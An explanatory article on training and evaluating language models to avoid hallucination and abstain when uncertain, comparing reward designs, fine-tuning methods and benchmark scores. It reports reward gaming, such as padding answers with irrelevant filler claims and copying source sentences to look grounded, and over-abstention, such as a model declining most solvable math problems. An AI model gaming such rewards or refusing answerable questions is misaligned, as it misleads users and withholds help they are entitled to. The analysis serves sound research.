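The weights λ and μ control how much detail and relevance matter. The table gives averages over six tests for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The win rate is how often a separate judge preferred the trained model's reply to the original model's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | True claims | False claims | Win rate |
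|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

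The model trained for precision and detail had the highest precision but the lowest win rate with the judge. It added general statements that were true but didn't help answer the question.

The paper's main model was trained with rewards for precision and relevance only, so its 23% increase in true claims came without any direct reward for detail. Even the precision-only model gave more true claims than the original, although the paper warns that such rewards lead to short replies. The extra 1 in F/(T + 1) may be one reason for the increase. A single true claim scores only 0.5, while ten true claims score 0.91, so a very short reply can't score well. The extra 1 makes little difference once a reply has 40 claims, so it probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

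The relevance term may not be a reliable safeguard. Amatya and colleagues tested a reward with the same components, called FactGRPO, and found that the relevance term contributed little. The reward kept rising as biographies gained "filler" claims, which are true but don't address the prompt. For every method that gave long answers, about two-fifths of those answers contained filler. Amatya and colleagues trained on a smaller scale, which might explain part of the difference, but their result is a good reason to count irrelevant claims separately.

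*Eat Your Precision* (2026) counts a part of the reply toward precision only if it is correct and necessary. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of this precision and the share of required points that the reply covers. Filler therefore lowers the reward, but someone has to decide in advance what a good answer should include.

A model that answers from supplied documents can also take the shortcut of copying sentences from them, which makes nearly every claim supported without making the answer more useful. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports that common defenses against copying only cause the problem to reappear elsewhere.

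### A checklist of what the model can say

Precision is easier to measure than recall because nobody has a complete list of the facts that belong in an answer. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds a partial list from the model's own replies. Its method, KLCF, samples eight replies to each question, splits them into claims and checks the claims against Wikipedia. It keeps the supported claims and removes duplicates and unimportant facts, leaving about 11 per question for a 14B model.

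The reward during training has three main parts:

- Recall is the share of the checklist that the reply states correctly.
- Precision is the share correct among the checklist facts that the reply addresses.
- Truthfulness is the average score that a small trained model gives to the reply's claims, including those not on the checklist.

Suppose the checklist covers all fifteen facts from the earlier example, and the truthfulness scores match the real probabilities. Leaving out the doubtful five lowers recall from 0.89 to 0.65 but raises precision and truthfulness from 0.89 to 0.98. The model should include them only if recall has more than about 29% of the weight. Li and colleagues gave it 25% in their preferred version, so the model would score slightly higher by leaving the doubtful claims out.

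The table shows how the weights affected Qwen2.5-14B. LongWiki is a set of questions based on Wikipedia, and its recall is the number of supported claims divided by 32, capped at 1.

| Weights for recall, precision and truthfulness | FActScore | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.8% | 66.1% | 43.5% | – |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 48.8% | 67.8% | 42.4% | 95.0% |
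| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 55.7% | 69.5% | 49.0% | 96.4% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 61.2% | 68.1% | 55.2% | 94.6% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 69.6% | 36.9% | 72.4% | 36.8% |

Training for truthfulness alone produces the most accurate claims but nearly halves LongWiki recall. The preferred version raises precision by almost 12 points without losing recall. Its 94.6% win rate is less impressive than it looks because it was measured against a pretrained model given only ten examples of how to answer.

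Li and colleagues' results are more mixed than their claim that rewards based on FActScore consistently sacrifice recall for precision. Training the same model with such a reward lowered recall on LongWiki but raised it slightly on the other two tests that measured it. In a separate comparison that started from a fine-tuned model, adding a simple count of claims to the FActScore reward brought the results close to those of KLCF. On LongFact, the combined score for precision and recall was 0.685 with the count and 0.692 with KLCF. The gap was wider on LongWiki, where the scores were 0.610 and 0.651. A developer could reasonably try the simple count first.

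The stronger argument for KLCF is speed. It takes about 20 hours of preparation, but it then needs no searches during training and computes rewards about five times as fast as FActScore when both run in parallel. Because rewarding recall encourages long replies, KLCF penalizes length. The penalty starts at 850 tokens and rises steadily to a full point at 2,048.

The checklist contains only facts that the model produced in its eight samples. This makes it a good target for training a model to say what it already knows, but a poor measure of whether an answer is complete.

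### Checking the reasoning instead of the answer

Some models write thousands of words of reasoning before a short answer, and that reasoning can contain false claims. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) splits the reasoning into claims and adds to the reward the share that a knowledge base supports. A correct final answer earns 2 points, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1. Under these scores, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only when the answer is more than two-thirds likely to be correct. The model earns another point for following the required format.

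On 300 SimpleQA questions, a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave wrong answers to 78.0% before training and 57.7% afterward. Refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. The number of correct answers stayed at only five, so the drop in errors came entirely from more refusals.

Checking the claims seems to have contributed little to that gain. The table shows the percentage of questions answered wrongly with different parts of the reward. Every version of the reward includes the format point.

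| Reward | SimpleQA | Chinese SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| Claims in the reasoning | 80.7% | 75.3% |
| Final answer or refusal | 60.7% | 41.0% |
| Both | 57.7% | 58.3% |
| Both, but a refusal earns −1 | 78.7% | 84.3% |

The table suggests that the reward for refusing taught the model where its knowledge ends, although Ren and colleagues credit the checks on its reasoning. Adding these claim checks reduced errors by only 3 points on SimpleQA and increased them by 17 on the Chinese version. The claim reward gave the best scores on two reasoning tests when used without the answer reward, so it may have benefits outside factual questions.

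Wang and colleagues also found little overall benefit from checking every claim in the reasoning. Checking helped when the model had a document to use but hurt performance on LongFact. They suggest that the checker treated tentative ideas, which the model later corrected, as final claims.

KnowRL is also hard to apply to long answers. When Amatya and colleagues tried it on open-ended prompts, the model never produced the required format, and the fact checker looked up Wikipedia pages by title, which ordinary questions don't include. As a result, the model could learn only from the judgment of its final answer.

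### Removing unreliable claims from the training data

Developers can also teach partial abstention with ordinary fine-tuning. Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026), in *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, edit a model's own replies and use the results as training targets:

1. The pretrained model answers a question after seeing four examples of the desired format.
2. A program or language model splits the reply into fragments, such as claims in a biography or steps in a calculation.
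3. A larger model checks the fragments against a Wikipedia article or a reference solution.
4. If the fragments are independent, HALT deletes the false ones. If each step depends on earlier ones, it replaces everything from the first error onward with "Unsure from here".
5. The model fine-tunes on the edited replies.

If a biography had a correct birthplace, a correct profession and an invented award, the training target would keep the first two facts. Labeling the question unknown because of the one error would waste them. If every fact were wrong, the whole target would be "Unsure from here".

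Franzmeyer and colleagues adjust how cautious the model becomes by sampling five replies, ranking them by accuracy, and choosing which one to edit into the training target. Editing the best reply leaves more content in the target and teaches the model to say more, while editing the third-best leaves less and makes the model more cautious. They avoid the two worst replies because training on them sometimes produced models that said almost nothing useful.

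The ranking applies to whole replies, so it doesn't show which claims the model can reliably repeat. If the model names the right award in one reply and different wrong awards in the other four, the lucky guess stays in the target whenever HALT selects that reply. Comparing each claim across all five samples would give a better estimate of how reliably the model can repeat it.

A cautious version of Llama 3 70B was trained with HALT on a mixture of biographies, math, medical questions and programming. On average, 87% of its fragments were correct, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning. Its completeness, the number of correct fragments divided by the number needed for a full answer, was only 25%. The abstract's figure of 53% is relative to ordinary fine-tuning, which implies that the ordinary model's completeness was about 47%. These averages suggest that HALT avoided roughly two false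 fragments for each correct one it lost.

Whether that is a good trade depends on the task. In a comparison using a less cautious setting, a judge preferred HALT's biographies to the original model's 66% of the time, but preferred HALT's answers in the other three subjects only 42% to 45% of the time. A biography is still useful with a few facts missing, but a program missing half its code may not run.

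For such cases, Franzmeyer and colleagues tried a version of HALT that keeps doubtful fragments and marks them "Uncertain". The unmarked fragments were about as accurate as those from ordinary HALT, and the full replies were about as complete as those from ordinary fine-tuning. A programmer could then test the marked lines instead of writing them from scratch. Franzmeyer and colleagues left biographies out of this experiment because a model could add any number of claims and mark them all uncertain.

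## Testing the trained model

Declining questions at random also reduces errors, so a lower error count doesn't show that a trained model has learned to recognize when it would be wrong. To test that, a developer has to compare the model with a simple alternative on new questions, and measure what the training made worse as well as what it improved.

### A test procedure

1. Set aside test questions that nobody has used to train the model, choose a confidence threshold or develop the method.
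2. Give the same questions to the untrained model and withhold its least confident answers, using a threshold tuned on separate questions.
3. Train the model at least three times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices during training. Test the final version from every run.
4. Report coverage and selective risk together.
5. Score the informativeness of the correct answers separately.
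6. Repeat the original model's tests of other abilities, such as arithmetic.

Terven and colleagues followed the first four steps in their study of Qwen3-14B. They excluded any test question whose identifier or wording matched that of a question from their earlier experiments. Some of the test questions may still have been in the model's pretraining data, a possibility researchers usually can't rule out for public question sets.

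The second step matters most, because comparison with an untuned baseline can make almost any training look good. The table shows results on TriviaQA, averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, with abstentions scored as 0.

| Method | Coverage | Selective risk | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Untrained model, raw confidence | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.075 |
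| Untrained model, adjusted confidence | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
| Best reinforcement learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 |

Reinforcement learning looks like a clear success compared with either of the first two rows, but slightly worse than no training when compared with the third. The second and third rows differ only in the adjustment, a formula with just two numbers to fit.

Their results also show why one training run isn't enough. They compared an error penalty that changed with the threshold in the prompt to a fixed penalty. The changing penalty scored 0.051 and 0.075 higher with the first two seeds but 0.019 lower with the third. A researcher who had stopped after one or two runs would have reported a large improvement. The separate selector's advantage over the tuned baseline was smaller but much steadier, between 0.016 and 0.020 with every seed.

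A developer should also test thresholds that the model didn't see in training. The reinforcement learning runs used 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90. When the stated threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, coverage fell by only about 2 percentage points for both the best variant and the version with a fixed penalty, so neither model had learned to adjust its caution much.

Measured selective risk is unreliable when a model answers very few questions. The tuned baseline's 0% risk on TriviaQA at the 0.85 threshold came from only two answers. A model that is wrong three times in four would get both right about 6% of the time. It takes about 60 answers without a mistake to be 95% confident that the true risk is below 5%.

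### Measuring what the answers still tell the reader

Coverage and risk don't show whether a model has become needlessly vague. One way to check is to sample ten answers from the untrained model and find the most specific level that it gets right at least half the time. If the untrained model correctly names Honolulu in eight of the ten and the trained model answers "the United States", training has made the answer needlessly vague. If the untrained model names a different city each time, the country is the better answer.

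For long answers, the number of correct claims serves a similar purpose. OpenAI reported this number alongside two error rates for GPT-5 in *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. The last column of the table is calculated from the others, assuming that every claim is either correct or wrong.

| Model | Claims that were wrong | Replies with a major wrong claim | Correct claims per reply | Wrong claims per reply |
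|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | about 1.1 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | about 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | about 1.0 |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | about 0.6 |

Both versions of GPT-5 have lower error rates than the models they replaced, but they also make fewer correct claims. The reasoning version made about 0.8 fewer wrong claims per reply than o3 and 0.5 fewer correct ones. The other version made about 0.4 fewer wrong claims than GPT-4o but 0.9 fewer correct ones, so it lost more than two correct claims for each wrong one it avoided. That might still be an improvement if the missing correct claims were padding, but we can't tell whether they were from a count of correct claims.

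The two error rates also differ because one is a share of claims and the other is a share of replies. For o3, about one claim in eight was wrong, and more than one reply in five contained a major error. A developer who reports either rate should state which one it is.

### Mistakes in grading

Terven and colleagues counted a reply as correct only if it exactly matched a listed answer after minor tidying. They then had 150 replies checked by hand, half from TriviaQA and half from NQ-Open.

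| Automatic grade | Replies | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 64 | All correct |
| Wrong | 62 | 40 correct, 19 wrong, 3 unclear |
| Abstention | 24 | All abstentions |

All the mistakes were in one direction. Exact matching never accepted a wrong answer in this sample, but it often rejected a right one.

Terven and colleagues chose replies by their automatic grade and by which methods would have released them, so some uncommon kinds of reply are probably overrepresented in the sample. The 40 out of 62 is therefore not an estimate for the whole test. Estimating the overall rate would require weighting each group of replies by its share of the test.

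The check was not fully independent. ChatGPT proposed a label for each reply, and one person reviewed the labels while seeing the reference answers. The reviewer could not see which method had produced a reply or how the program had graded it, which should at least have kept the reviewer from favoring one method.

In the main comparison, correcting the labels hardly changed the selector's advantage over the tuned baseline on TriviaQA, which went from 0.0183 to 0.0180. The selector's score on NQ-Open changed more, from −0.012 to −0.004. The advantage was stable partly because both methods chose from the same set of answers. Grading errors could do more harm when training changes how a model words its answers. For example, a model that learns to write "Honolulu, Hawaii" may appear to get worse if the answer key lists only "Honolulu".

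A language model can recognize such variations, but developers need to test its grading too. Terven and colleagues tested one on 56 artificial cases that required judgment. It labeled 44 (79%) correctly, and they rejected it because they had required 90%. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, updated several of its benchmarks in August and attributed a slight rise in scores to more reliable grading. The ranking of models stayed largely the same, so a grader may be good enough to compare models even when the scores are slightly inaccurate.

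Recognizing an abstention can be just as difficult. Terven and colleagues avoided the problem by accepting only the exact reply "IDK" as an abstention, but an ordinary assistant can decline in many ways. A grader that mistakes some abstentions for wrong answers adds more errors for models that abstain more often. Suppose a model answers 300 of 1,000 questions correctly and 100 wrongly, and declines the other 600. If the grader mistakes one abstention in twenty for a wrong answer, it will count 130 errors, and the selective risk will rise from 25% to 30%. The same grader would add only three errors for a model that declined 60 questions.

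Counting hedged answers as abstentions makes a model look safer than it is. "I'm not sure, but I think it was Chicago" still gives the reader a false answer when Chicago is wrong. A sensible rule is to count any reply that names an answer as an answer, however hedged, and to assess the hedge separately as a report of confidence.

### Other kinds of questions

Training on factual questions can damage a model's other abilities. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, a model trained with R-Tuning abstained on 91.3% of the questions, so it answered at most 8.7% correctly. A model trained with TruthRL kept an accuracy of 84.6%. One possible reason for the difference is that R-Tuning taught the model to decline questions that looked unfamiliar. A math problem about invented people and their apples will look unfamiliar even when the model can easily work out the answer.

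A model can also answer too readily on new material, as Terven and colleagues' selector did on NQ-Open. Developers should therefore test for both failures, ideally on subjects the model's users will ask about.

Some questions have no correct answer. AbstentionBench (2025), which Pan and colleagues used to test TIAR in 2026, includes questions with false premises and questions that lack necessary information. Terven and colleagues contrast these with their own questions, which all have a reference answer even if the model can't produce it. A model could do well on one kind of question and badly on the other.

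The question "In what year did Marie Curie win the Nobel Peace Prize?" has a false premise, since she never won it. Answering "I don't know" avoids a false date but leaves the reader believing that she won the prize. A more informative answer would explain that her Nobel Prizes were in physics and chemistry. The grader has to accept that correction, even though it doesn't contain the words "I don't know".

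Tests with unanswerable questions also need answerable ones, preferably ones that look similar, such as when Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The common measure, abstention F1, only partly prevents a model from scoring well by declining everything. It is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of the model's abstentions that were on unanswerable questions, and the share of unanswerable questions that it declined. If half of the questions are unanswerable, a model that declines every question has an F1 of 67%. If four-fifths are unanswerable, its F1 is 89%. An evaluation therefore also has to report accuracy on the answerable questions.

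### Leading models on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful public test of abstention in leading models because it records wrong answers separately from abstentions. An AI agent wrote the questions from reliable sources and people reviewed them, so old questions are fairly easy to replace.

Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, launched version 1.1 in October 2026. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions on 42 topics, down from 6,000 in the first version. The company removed questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had already published, then added new ones, so scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades each reply as correct, wrong, partly correct or not attempted.

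Artificial Analysis reports a net score, correct answers minus wrong ones, and a hallucination rate with an unusual denominator:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + declined)

The rate is the share of wrong replies among the questions that the model did not answer correctly. It differs from both the share of all questions answered wrongly and the selective risk.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% of the questions correct and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so the model got about 12% of the questions wrong. Its hallucination rate is those errors as a share of the 21% it didn't answer correctly, or about 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

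Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that Carbon's 4.2% was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. Voss wrongly presents this figure as the rate of hallucination on factual questions in general. If Carbon answered at least 45% correctly, it got at most 2.3% of all the questions wrong.

An earlier article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all answers. It also reports that Gemini 3 Pro answered 54% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 88%. These figures are inconsistent with that definition, because they would add up to 142%.

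The table compares the three models on the same basis. The ranges for Carbon are estimates. The lower limit for correct answers comes from Voss, and the upper limit follows from Carbon's net score, which was no higher than the third-best result, 64.

| Model | Test version | Correct | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 54% | about 40% | 88% | 13 |
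| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 45–65% | 1.5–2.3% | 4.2% | 43–64 |

Fable gives many more correct answers than Carbon, but also far more wrong ones. Carbon is better, whatever its exact accuracy, if one error is as bad as losing more than about 3.5 correct answers, while Fable is better if an error is only slightly worse than losing one correct answer.

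The hallucination rate is easy to misuse even when defined correctly. The third-lowest rate on version 1.1, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. On the first version, Artificial Analysis recorded a rate of 1% for the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B. Small models store few facts, but one that declines nearly every question will still have a low rate. If LFM3-1.7B answered 5% of the questions correctly, for example, a rate of 8% would mean that it answered 7.6% of them incorrectly, more than it got right.

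Unlike the net score, the hallucination rate can also get worse when a model improves. Suppose Fable correctly answered one more question in every hundred instead of declining it. Its errors would stay at 12, but the denominator would shrink from 21 to 20, so its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%. Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, so the extra correct answer would slightly lower Fable's score on the index.

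When version 1.1 launched, net scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models, so there is little sign that the models had memorized the public questions. But those questions were new, and developers had hardly had a chance to train on them. The comparison will be more informative if Artificial Analysis repeats it in a year.

### Other scores and their denominators

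SimpleQA Verified tests short answers from memory. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. These scores don't show how many of the other 27.9% of questions Gemini 3 Pro declined and how many it got wrong. Given its 88% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, it probably got most of them wrong.

HalluHard tests conversations instead of single questions. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and a second model asks two follow-ups to each. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. Search halved the rate but still left a serious problem. GPT-5.2 Thinking hallucinated in 38.2% of cases with search. Both models are much older than the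 ones leading AA-Omniscience in late 2026, so these figures are weak evidence about current models.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 4.2% for the model on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The match with Gemini 4 Carbon's 4.2% is a coincidence. OpenAI doesn't define the denominator, and the benchmark probably doesn't measure performance on factual questions. Elsewhere in the announcement, OpenAI describes a test in which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities. The ratio of 12.2 to 4.2 is 2.9, so the benchmark is most likely the same test.

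| Score | Model | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2% wrong, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Questions not answered correctly |
| 72.1% correct, SimpleQA Verified | Gemini 3 Pro | All questions |
| About 30% hallucinated, HalluHard with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | "Cases" from three-turn conversations |
| 4.2%, OpenAI's internal benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | Not stated |

### What developers disclose about their training

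These scores don't show whether a developer deliberately taught a model to abstain, or how. Meta described its procedure for Llama 3 in some detail in 2024. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it credited its research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment in general terms, but didn't describe a reward or training data for abstaining.

Mashable asked Google why the system cards for its Gemini models, the documents that describe their testing, lacked data on hallucination. A spokesperson said that Google takes a rigorous approach to measuring qualities such as helpfulness, tone and sycophancy, and called improving factuality an ongoing effort, but didn't explain why the data was missing.

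The drop from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro to about 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon is probably too large to come from the new questions alone. Google may well have changed how its models decide when to decline. But a reward for abstaining, a stricter system prompt or a separate confidence check could each produce the same score. Unless Google explains what it did, the result isn't evidence for any published training method.

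### Asking the same question again

Artificial Analysis asks each AA-Omniscience question once, so its scores don't measure whether a model would give the same answer if asked again. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures how often models get easy questions right every time. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that a rival company's model scored highest, at 92.4%. Perfect consistency is a demanding standard because a model with a 99% chance of answering a question correctly has only a 37% chance of doing so a hundred times in a row.

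A model can be inconsistent about when it abstains. If it declines a question 80% of the time and guesses the rest of the time, someone who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one guess, and may mistake that guess for knowledge. A developer can measure this by asking each test question several times and recording how often the model answers, declines and errs.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested chatbots' consistency by asking leading ones the same questions of public interest every day for ten weeks. The subjects ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff graded the replies to 22 of the questions by hand for factual accuracy, openness about uncertainty and sources, up-to-date information, consistency, and balance on civic questions.

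Full Fact's results were mixed, but the chatbots answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the main false claims associated with the more sensitive topics. Full Fact found only a few clear failures of consistency, including one model that stopped giving a coherent answer. With 22 questions, the study is better for showing how replies vary from day to day than for estimating how often chatbots are wrong.

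More often, the chatbots answered confidently when they should have added a qualification. Some presented outdated policies or figures as current. Abstention training may not help if the model gives the same outdated answer every time, and training against an outdated answer key would reinforce the mistake.

Several chatbots also described a rule that applied in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied to all of it. With such rules, unlike with birthplaces, a broader answer is riskier than a specific one. For example, prescriptions are free in Scotland, but England charges for them. A model that has learned to name a larger place when it is unsure would get questions about local rules wrong, so a test of informativeness should include them as well as questions about birthplaces.
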